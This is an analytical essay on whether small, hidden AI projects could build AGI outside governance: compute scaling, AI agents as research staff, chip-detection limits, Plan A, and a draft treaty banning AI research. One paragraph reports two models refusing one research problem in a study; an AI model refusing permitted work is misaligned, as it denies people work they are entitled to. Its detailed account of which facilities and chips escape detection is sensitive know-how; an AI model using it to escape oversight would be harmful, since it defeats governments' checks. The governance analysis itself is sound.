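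Small experiments can also mislead researchers. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. They underestimated how much data was needed, partly because they based the rule on models that were too small. The mistake hardly mattered at the sizes they tested but grew with scale. DeepMind's Chinchilla project corrected it in 2022 with experiments that took about 10²³ FLOP, as much computing as the team of five could do in a year.

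But the dependence on scale may come from what researchers have looked for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field found methods suited to large amounts of compute because companies kept buying more of it, so researchers had little reason to look for other methods. Barnett also expects strict limits to push researchers toward methods that need less compute. A limit meant to prevent small AGI projects could therefore encourage research that would make them possible, including the search for a method like the one Byrnes expects.

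A state's chance of finding such a project depends heavily on whether the team's method needs scale. A team can look for a method on a few chips without attracting attention. If the method depends on scale, the team then has to get thousands more chips, as SSI did when it made its deal with Nvidia, and the government would have a good chance of noticing. A team whose method works well on eight H100s never has to expand.

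### AI agents as research staff

Barnett measured hardware, but a project also needs people to think of experiments, write the code and interpret the results. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do much of this. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanochat, had an agent work for two days on improving the training of a small language model. According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied them to a somewhat larger model, which made its training 11% faster.

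The company Prime Intellect tried something similar with much more computing power. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. In about 10,000 runs, they cut the step count from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930, or by 2%. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes the company's later test of 18 models in 153 runs, each with eight Nvidia H200s. In the results table, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 comes first with 2,726 steps. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, reached 2,930.

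METR got less impressive results from somewhat older models. It gave each agent 32 H100s and up to $10,000 for five days. The agents started from a record that people had spent almost two years improving. The best two made training 1% and 1.5% faster, which METR considers equal to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Two of the older models found no improvements, and their apparent progress was random variation between runs.

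The best direct comparison with human experts is a more recent study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research problems and recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each expert or AI model got 40 hours of computing on one H100 and decided which experiments to run, while a separate AI model wrote the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, so it could typically reach the same score in less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

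Every experiment on these problems got a quick and reliable score, which made them easier for AI than real research in one important way. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. The AI models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Someone still had to choose the problems, which may be the hardest part of finding a new route to AGI.

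None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this doesn't clearly show a limit of AI. Like the better models, the experts mostly combined known methods, and 40 hours on one chip may leave little time for anything more ambitious. In the speedrun, a third of the records since January 2025 introduced original ideas, but none of the first four that credited AI agents did.

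Agents can still help a person test an original idea. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that agents made speculative ideas much easier to try in a contest for small models, and that alternatives to the Transformer sometimes did well. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in about a week, compared with 23% for two human researchers.

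A small project therefore needs fewer people than it did in 2024. On problems with a clear score, one capable researcher can now direct agents that run experiments day and night for about a thirtieth of what experts cost. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, the smallest possible team is the one or two people with the central idea, and agents can do much of the work that the rest of the team used to do.

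### Is compute or labor the bottleneck?

One of the speedrun contributors METR interviewed said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This was true for people working by hand on a tiny model. When METR replaced the people with agents, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs, partly because its setup was wasteful. Prime Intellect's two agents used 14,000 chip-hours for their 2% improvement. At Jaffe and Sherburn's assumed price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, those hours would cost $35,000, several times what each of METR's two contributors had spent on all their records. The team of five could do the same work on its own chips in about ten weeks.

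Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra researchers can make up for missing chips if it is high, but not if it is zero. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity using records from four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labor and compute could easily replace each other. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimate fell to about zero.

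The two results are consistent with the difference between discovery and large-scale training. Researchers can often replace a big experiment with a small one, but they can't learn how a method behaves in a huge model without training something fairly large. Automation therefore helps small projects most with discovery, and does much less for a project whose method depends on scale, since automated researchers can't replace thousands of chips. Big companies have both the chips and the agents, and their research labor increasingly depends on compute too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

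A small team could get around its lack of chips if its AI improved its own methods fast enough, with each improvement making the next easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model ability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9%, using a survey of Anthropic's engineers that probably overstates the benefit. They think the figure has been rising, so it could pass 15% before long. But their calculation assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that they don't, a team with eight chips would find it harder to reach that threshold than a large company would.

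A project that replaces staff with agents also has fewer employees who could report it, which weakens any policy that relies on whistleblowers. If it rents the agents, though, the AI company that runs them receives its instructions and much of its code, and can refuse to help. Two of Anthropic's models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused to work on one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight problems. A team that runs downloaded weights on its own chips avoids both risks, but its agents and experiments have to share hardware.

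## Estimates of how many AI chips could stay hidden

Some AI methods are useful only with thousands of chips, so a government that could find every large collection of chips would also find the teams that depend on them. Two estimates from July 2026 show how close governments could get to that. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, estimates how small a data center must be to escape detection. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, estimates what share of the world's AI chips the United States and China could locate if they worked together. Both groups were thinking about treaties and worried most about governments cheating, but their estimates can also be used to judge how much a private team could do unnoticed.

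### Five ways to look for chips

| Method | One gaming card | Eight H100s | 4,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales records | One buyer among millions | The buyer's name, if the seller kept it | The buyer, and often the data center |
| Satellite images | Nothing | Nothing | A building that is hard to tell from others |
| Power records | Nothing | A small business | A steady load, like a factory's |
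| Inspections | Only by searching homes | Only with an address | Only with an address, which is easier to get |
| Informants | Perhaps nobody | A handful of people | Dozens of staff, plus suppliers and investors |

Sales records are the best place to start, because so few companies can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An investigator can begin with what the factories produced and follow the chips from buyer to buyer. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips this way rather than searching for data centers, partly because they doubt that a search would find every one that matters.

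Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are somewhere in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for the largest buildings.

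Illegally traded chips are the hardest to trace. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled capacity has left no public evidence.

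Trade records can sometimes reveal very small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The average shipment was worth $268,000, enough to buy six or seven H100s at $40,000 each, which is about what the team of five would need. But these chips crossed several borders in breach of export controls, and the investigators were looking for such violations. A legal domestic sale of eight H100s to a startup would give nobody a reason to investigate.

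Data centers can be recognized in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Few buildings of that size have such equipment. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers. It found every one in his sample that drew more than 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The laboratory with 4,000 H100s draws 5 megawatts, so a satellite search might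 well miss it too.

Electricity companies can look for customers whose power use barely changes around the clock, as a data center's does, because most commercial buildings use much less at night. Paper mills, smelters, cold stores and bitcoin mines also show this pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. But the United States has millions of commercial customers that draw roughly 100 kilowatts, about as much as a facility with 100 H100s and ten times as much as the team of five.

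Power measurements are far more informative at a site that inspectors already know. During training, all the chips repeat the same cycle of work in step, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to track this rhythm with a meter for the whole site. In simulations where the operator hid nothing, the method recognized at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It could catch a company that trains a model while claiming only to run one, but someone would first have to find the building and install the meter.

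Inspections have the same limitation. An inspector inside a building can count the chips and check what they are doing, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin such visits immediately if they had access to the data centers. They also discuss chips that report their own location, which would make some visits unnecessary. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists the amount and location of compute as things governments can verify now or soon. Such checks are realistic for companies that own data centers and expect to stay in business, but checking gaming cards would mean inspecting millions of homes.

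People who know about a project, such as employees or the electrician who installed the wiring, can report it whatever its size. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a small facility employs fewer people and attracts less attention, so smaller projects are also less likely to be reported. But reports depend less on hardware than other sources of evidence do. A former colleague may know what eight H100s are being used for, which satellite images and electricity bills can't show.

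### The search fails below about 10,000 H100s

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorted them by purpose. Some measures stop people from misusing chips in monitored buildings, some bring newly made chips into those buildings, and the rest find chips that already exist elsewhere. For each purpose, they looked for a "breaking point", the point at which dangerous AI needs so little compute that the measures stop working.

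Koopmanschap and Barten found no particular number of chips at which oversight of monitored buildings breaks down. Inspectors can watch each chip separately and, if they are still unsure what it is doing, turn off the power to the whole building. New chips also look manageable, since governments could follow each one from the factory to its destination and, in the worst case, halt production. Stealing a few chips is easier than stealing thousands, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular number at which tracking breaks down.

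If nobody tries to hide existing chips, facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but below that size the chance of finding them falls sharply. If somebody tries to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that about a million chips have no traceable owner, which is a rough upper limit for any single hidden cluster.

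Ten thousand H100s can do a lot of work. At 40% of their top speed, they would perform

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year,

which is about six times the training compute of GPT-4. All three example projects are below this size. The laboratory with 4,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in about five months without being large enough for a satellite search to find it reliably.

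A treaty may therefore set a limit on training compute that nobody can enforce by searching. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a certain amount of compute. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take a facility with 10,000 H100s almost eight years. A third sets it at 10²⁵, which would take a month. The strictest, a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take three days, and requires monitoring of anything larger than 16 H100s. That threshold is about 1/600 of the size that satellites can find, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, informants and owners who obey the law.

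The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it rests on a single analysis by Clymer, whose program missed only four facilities. A more determined search might find smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. An agency could also combine several weak signs, such as an unusual electricity bill and a purchase that doesn't fit the company's stated business. The number of chips that could stay hidden from a well-equipped state could therefore be lower than 10,000.

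The amount of computing that could stay hidden is likely to rise over time, because satellites detect heat and chips are doing more computing per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a building that gives off 10 megawatts of heat could do about ten times as much computing in five years as it does today. Spreading training over many sites also weakens any rule based on the size of a single site.

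Koopmanschap and Barten left ordinary graphics cards out of their analysis, and say more research is needed on whether people could use them to break an agreement. Neither the search they describe nor the treaties they examined would therefore cover someone with one gaming card. If Byrnes is right about how little hardware AGI needs, this is the most important omission.

### Plan A's estimate that governments could trace 98.5%

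The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, describing the scenario as a recommendation to governments rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centers that each side can inspect. They also make AI research public.

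The best-known estimate comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), in which Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, reports that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the stages of the scenario's search for chips. First, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them. Within a year, governments have accounted for the chips of every company that owns more than 0.001% of the world's computing capacity, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents at that point in the story. They can't trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or because owners have scrapped the chips. Satellite images reveal half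 of this 1%. To find the rest, the two governments offer cash and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

Epoch AI's 78% and Plan A's 98.5% are compatible because they describe different situations. Epoch AI had only public information, and nobody had to answer its questions. Plan A assumes that the two most powerful governments open their companies' books and send inspectors to each other's sites. Its 98.5% is an estimate for an agreement that doesn't exist. That figure would be hard to achieve in China, where perhaps a third of the computing capacity came from smugglers, unless the amnesty persuaded many of them or their customers to talk.

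If governments accounted for 98.5% of today's 20.2 million AI chips, about 300,000 would still be missing, enough for 75 laboratories with 4,000 chips each or almost 38,000 teams with eight. A small project might not need any of the missing chips. In the first year, the governments would check only companies with at least 2,800 H100-equivalents, so they would examine the laboratory but not the team of five, even if Nvidia's records contained the team's address. Later, every buyer of AI chips would have to register and accept inspections, so the team would have to comply, give up its chips or break the law. The person with the gaming card could carry on as before, because Plan A mainly regulates specialized AI chips.

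### Why consumer devices are a small part of the plan

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers, instead of in a data center, would take 5 to 10% of all such devices in the world. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander explains that small chips linked over a distance achieve far less than their combined speed suggests, because they have little memory and spend too much time waiting for one another. The largest successful distributed training run was about 0.1% the size of a frontier run, and it used proper AI chips. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting 5 to 10% of the world's computers, but not doing so secretly.

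This could change if the world produced many more devices. At current growth rates, the amount of consumer hardware would double by the mid-2030s, and an economic boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner. Plan A suggests that governments could then limit production through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, neither of which would require people to hand in their laptops.

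The estimate applies to frontier models like today's, which take enormous amounts of compute. It is irrelevant to a method that works on one card, because the owner of that card doesn't need anyone else's.

### Why Plan A's authors accept some hidden projects

Plan A doesn't expect monitoring to find everything. It argues that a hidden project would be too slow to matter, because progress in AI depends heavily on compute and the monitored companies would have much more of it. Alexander reports the Plan A estimate that if China hid the missing 1.5% and used it to train the most dangerous military AI it could, that AI would take more than a decade to start improving itself fast enough to give China a decisive advantage.

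In the discussion of *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, a member of the team said that even a government that had secretly diverted chips before the agreement would have only about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before it. The government would also struggle to use the best legal AI models for its research, because monitors would be watching how people used them. The team puts the chance that such a project reaches the level of top human experts in every field, undetected, before 2040 at around 10%. It is more worried about the agreement itself, which it gives about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then.

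By the same reasoning, a private team should have almost no chance, since it would have a tiny fraction of the hidden government project's hardware and no state to protect it from inspectors. Plan A is designed to preserve this disadvantage. In the scenario, governments get most of their progress from bigger training runs and deliberately slow the improvement of algorithms, because anyone can copy a published algorithm without the money and chips needed to copy a data center.

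The argument fails if someone finds a method that needs little compute, as Alexander accepts. Once people can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware that a university owns, he writes, "trustless deals become impossible", because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the required compute falls. A job for 10,000 H100s would fit on eight after a little over ten years if the requirement halved every year, or after six and a half years if it fell by two-thirds every year.

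Those calculations assume a steady decline, whereas Byrnes expects a sudden one. In the same discussion, a reader asked how the team had allowed for a secret project that rushed to build a brain-like AI. A team member replied that large jumps in AI design that work on little compute have been rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. The team member would worry more if there were a reason to expect Plan A to increase the effort put into such a discovery, and mentioned that progress in neuroscience might make it easier.

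Barnett's study gives part of such a reason, since he expects limits on compute to push researchers toward methods that use less of it. The effect would be strong for anyone outside the system, who would have no other methods to work on, but weak at the licensed companies, because Plan A gives them more chips every year. By the mid-2030s, the scenario also has huge numbers of AIs as good as the best human scientists. Monitors could keep them out of a secret laboratory, but the AIs might speed up neuroscience for everyone, including people looking for Byrnes's method.

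A hidden project that has fallen behind could also catch up if the leaders pause. In Plan A, the monitored companies pause in 2035, once their AIs match top human experts, and spend about five years making sure that those AIs are safe. A hidden project could keep working during those years, with all the published research to help it. The monitored AIs might help governments find the project or defend against it, and Plan A expects detection to improve over time. But having more capable AIs protects people only if someone can use them to stop the hidden project.

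An algorithm that produced superintelligence on modest hardware would probably undermine the agreement even before a private team used it. In another discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could run larger secret projects than any outsider. If both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out, and neither could rely on counting chips.

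Alexander concludes that governments should get what they want from an agreement within a few decades, before hardware needs have fallen too far. He mentions "some cheap things" that could slow the fall, but thinks stopping it entirely might take measures that seem authoritarian or a general economic slowdown.

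## Proposals to ban AI research or make it public

The most direct way to stop AI's hardware needs from falling is to ban the research that lowers them. In November 2025, Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A small independent project would be committing a crime under the treaty. Plan A would instead publish almost all AI research, so such a project could use the best methods in the world.

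The drafters think that a limit on chips would not stay effective for long by itself. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The team of five could do that much computing in five weeks. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. The drafters doubt that this is possible and also consider it morally undesirable.

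Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and the next such discovery might come with little warning. They also worry about alternatives to today's neural networks, which would probably need far less compute. Byrnes describes this possibility, and the drafters concede that their agreement would be inadequate if such an approach succeeded.

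### Limits on training and chips

The treaty would begin with the United States and China, which would press other countries to join. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took and costs about a million dollars. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to hand over their code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

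A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The proposal acknowledges that governments can't stop people from using these models, but says they can prevent large changes to them.

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a facility open to inspection. They would register each cluster's location, chip types and serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

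| | One gaming card | Eight H100s | 4,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the owner register the chips? | No | No | Yes |
| Time to reach 10²² FLOP, above which a run needs permission | 10 years | 5 weeks | 2 hours |
| Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which training is illegal | 1,000 years | 10 years | 1 week |
| May the project look for much better ways to train general AI? | No | No | No |

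The two smaller projects could hardly reach the threshold for the ban on large training runs. In its explanation of the thresholds, MIRI says it chose low numbers out of caution, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. It also admits that governments probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. A commenter on the explanation thought superintelligence might take only 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on a single H100. The commenter argued that nobody could enforce a limit that low, so a sensible plan shouldn't depend on one.

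Research often takes less compute than the treaty's thresholds. Barnett's study suggests that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the methods he examined. A treaty that limited only chips and training runs would still allow a small team to do this kind of work.

### What researchers could no longer do

The draft treaty therefore restricts research directly, whatever hardware it uses. The restrictions would cover research on major improvements in training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways to make them. An international technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. The rules could extend to brain-inspired AI if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would stay legal.

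The ban on dangerous research would also cover funding, teaching and publishing it. Each government would set penalties severe enough to deter people, and an agency would stay in touch with researchers in related fields. The proposal also leaves room for incentives. Its precedent is a center founded in 1994 that helped former Soviet nuclear scientists stay in peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

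If one country suspected another of breaking the rules, it could demand an explanation within five days. A council, initially just the United States and China, could then order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a country could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. These actions could target any "State or other actor", including a private team. They would have to be proportionate, and the other members would agree not to treat them as aggression.

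The draft treaty also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, which avoids the difficulty of proving what a project is for.

Force is much better suited to large projects than small ones. The drafters' precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 airstrikes on its nuclear sites, both attacks on large facilities that took years to build. Destroying eight chips would set a team back some money and a few weeks, but its members would still know the method. The treaty's international inspections also suit small projects poorly, because the United States and China would both have to approve each one and no country would have to accept more than 20 a year. Domestic police and courts would have to deal with most small teams, once somebody had found them.

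### Looking for a team that nobody knows about

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could enforce such a ban. He considers three kinds of violator: governments with secret data centers, well-known companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and "rogue academics" or other researchers with few resources. He thinks the academics might act out of conviction, and expects any progress they make to be slow or to come from an entirely new approach.

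Most small independent projects would be in this last group, and inspectors wouldn't find them by looking for their hardware. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable", because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. He lists 28 measures that could help enforce a ban, but only eight are meant to deal with secret projects. Most of the others, such as stationing auditors in an office or having an AI review a company's code, require an organization or a data center that inspectors already know about.

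Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests modeling rewards on the American program for reporting financial misconduct, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties the government collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A percentage works well when the violator is a bank, but five people whose main asset is eight chips can't pay a large fine, so a government would probably have to offer a fixed sum instead.

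The draft treaty would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that kept someone from reporting a violation, and it would offer asylum to informants and their families. The hope is that some people inside secret projects will be afraid of what they are helping to build. On the team of five, one member with doubts would be enough to expose the project.

Without an informant, investigators would have to begin with people, as Bostrom suggested. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI. An agency could check their publications, job changes and chip rentals, and listen for rumors among people who know them. Some violators might publish their results or organize events because they believe the ban is wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific literature for signs of secret nuclear work. But a nuclear program also needs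 uranium and large industrial plants, whereas AI research has little physical footprint apart from its chips.

Inspectors could then interview researchers. International inspectors already have the right to question staff at chemical plants, and Scher suggests that a researcher's home country could supervise the interviews to prevent abuse. He would add lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not found them reliable for screening. Suppose an agency interviews 30,000 researchers, five of whom belong to an illegal team. A test that catches 80% of liars and wrongly accuses 5% of honest people would flag four members of the team and about 1,500 innocent researchers. Interviews would be more useful for following up a tip than for screening a whole profession.

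A search under warrant could show whether a group is doing banned research, because researchers usually keep notes, code and records of their experiments. Scher proposes that an international judge approve searches, so that governments neither protect their own violators nor harass foreigners. Investigators would still need a reason to search a particular home or office. They could also run sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit for an illegal project or to look for chips to rent. These would catch people willing to deal with strangers, but a team of old friends with its own chips doesn't need to.

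If a team's method needs a lot of compute, inspectors could still catch the team when it tries to use a big data center. Scher recommends that inspectors check all training code there for unfamiliar methods.

Scher warns that AI could make it harder to find secret projects by looking for the experts who work on them. For now, most AI research needs both experts and compute, but once AI can do the research, a secret project will need only compute. He suggests, among other things, preventing the spread of AI models that can do such research. It may be too late for that, at least in part, because anyone can download Kimi K3, which did well in the NanoGPT speedrun.

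Even so, a ban could have a large effect without catching many people. Most researchers want to work legally, and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, the threefold improvement that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years.

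That calculation is probably too optimistic about small projects. Most of the lost effort would come from large companies, and the people who continued would be those most willing to break the law. A few hundred determined researchers might make very little steady progress but still find one important new idea. A ban would make Byrnes's scenario less likely mainly because fewer people would be looking for the method, and they would have fewer public results to build on.

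### Plan A's public research

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principle is to buy time and its second is "total research transparency". Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would do their research in special data centers, and anyone in the world could see their code, experiments and training methods. The public could also buy computing time there and test the newest models.

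Model weights and some training data would stay secret, even from the researchers. To make theft harder, each research center would send out only about 1 megabyte of data per second, and the public would get a copy of everything sent. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that smuggling out a model over the network would take decades, but that is true only of models with hundreds of trillions of weights. A thief who had the whole connection could take a model with 594 billion weights, like Thinking Machines' newest, in a week. For models of that size, security would depend more on somebody noticing the theft.

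The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with three alternatives and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Policy | Who sees new methods | Share that leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish nearly everything | Everyone | 67% |
| Filter what leaves the data center | Researchers and government auditors, plus readers of censored reports | 47% |
| Seal the data center | Researchers and auditors, who may not leave or communicate with outsiders | 14% |
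| Ban research that needs a lot of compute | Nobody, since the research stops | Not applicable |

Publishing leaks less than 100% of progress because some of it comes from better training data, which would partly stay secret. Filtering still leaks almost half because researchers go home knowing the main ideas. The plan therefore argues that secrecy would have large downsides and achieve little unless governments were willing to lock researchers in.

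But these estimates are more convincing for hidden government projects than for private ones. A government has spies who can question or bribe researchers, whereas the team of five has to rely on gossip and published papers, so the difference between 67% and 47% might be much larger for that team. The people who made the estimates also say that they are not security experts, and *Additional research for Plan A* adds that they had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

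### The dispute over publication

The best argument for publication is that AI companies are hard to assess without it. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by someone who works at METR, describes METR's work on its recent report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and could not just ask them to describe their training. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the answers. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the plans, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

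If the research were public, thousands of outsiders could notice dangerous practices, including rival companies with the knowledge and the motive to report them. Governments wouldn't have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate. But according to the post, publishing the research would also destroy very valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China, and governments would probably adopt a weaker system based on outside auditors.

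All of this applies to companies that regulators already know about. A secret team would read the published research without publishing its own. Publication could still indirectly help governments deal with such teams, because officials would learn early that a method was getting close to needing only eight chips, although everyone else would learn this on the same day.

When the AI Futures Project discussed Plan A with readers in July 2026, one commenter considered its publication requirement a fatal flaw, because researchers might well discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware and would then have to publish it. The commenter wanted security clearances for advanced AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading their results, as with secret work on radar and nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials would be constantly present in each other's laboratories.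 The commenter accepted that the two governments might misuse a shared secret, but hoped that a delay would give humanity time to find a way out.

A member of the team replied that limiting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that restricting speech is usually bad for other reasons too. The member was still open to stricter rules if they had political support and there were some way to reduce the harm.

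The two sides also disagree about why people invent new methods. The team expects companies to spend less on finding better algorithms if they must share them immediately, because a company would gain little from a risky new design that its rivals could copy the same day. The commenter answered that most progress in AI has come from people giving their ideas away, including the Transformer, which Google published and its rivals used. Many researchers want recognition for their work, and laboratories have had to let them publish in order to hire them. According to another comment, a member of the Plan A team found this argument compelling on a podcast, and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

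Publication is therefore a weaker defense against small projects than it first seemed. Other readers pointed out that it is also irreversible. A government that regrets releasing a new method can't take it back, and people might use it to improve models whose weights they already have. Secrecy can fail too, but a government that keeps a method secret can still decide to publish it later.

Another participant doubted that governments could control algorithms, whether in public or in secret. The participant imagined an American regulator with 200 employees, 50 of whom had joined because they worried that a data center in the ocean was harming fish. In this scenario, an Indian company quietly trains a better model, and several other companies copy it before the regulator understands what changed. The participant thought such a system could slow progress by at most a factor of two, and would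 rather destroy the factories that make advanced chips.

The team thought that destroying the factories might be as good as Plan A, but pointed out that it would give a secret project a bigger advantage. There would be little other AI to compete with, so a modest number of hidden chips could matter a great deal. A small private group that found an efficient method would also have this advantage, since its gaming cards would keep working for some years after the factories were gone.

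### Civil liberties

Scher warns that governments could use measures like his for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He thinks whistleblowing carries little risk of this, while other measures would need extremely careful safeguards.

The danger is greatest with small teams, because they can search for a better learning algorithm using only mathematics and an ordinary computer. With no large data center to look for, the state would have to watch thousands of people because they know enough to find such an algorithm, without evidence that they had done anything wrong. If its tests were as accurate as those in the example above, almost everyone it accused would be innocent.

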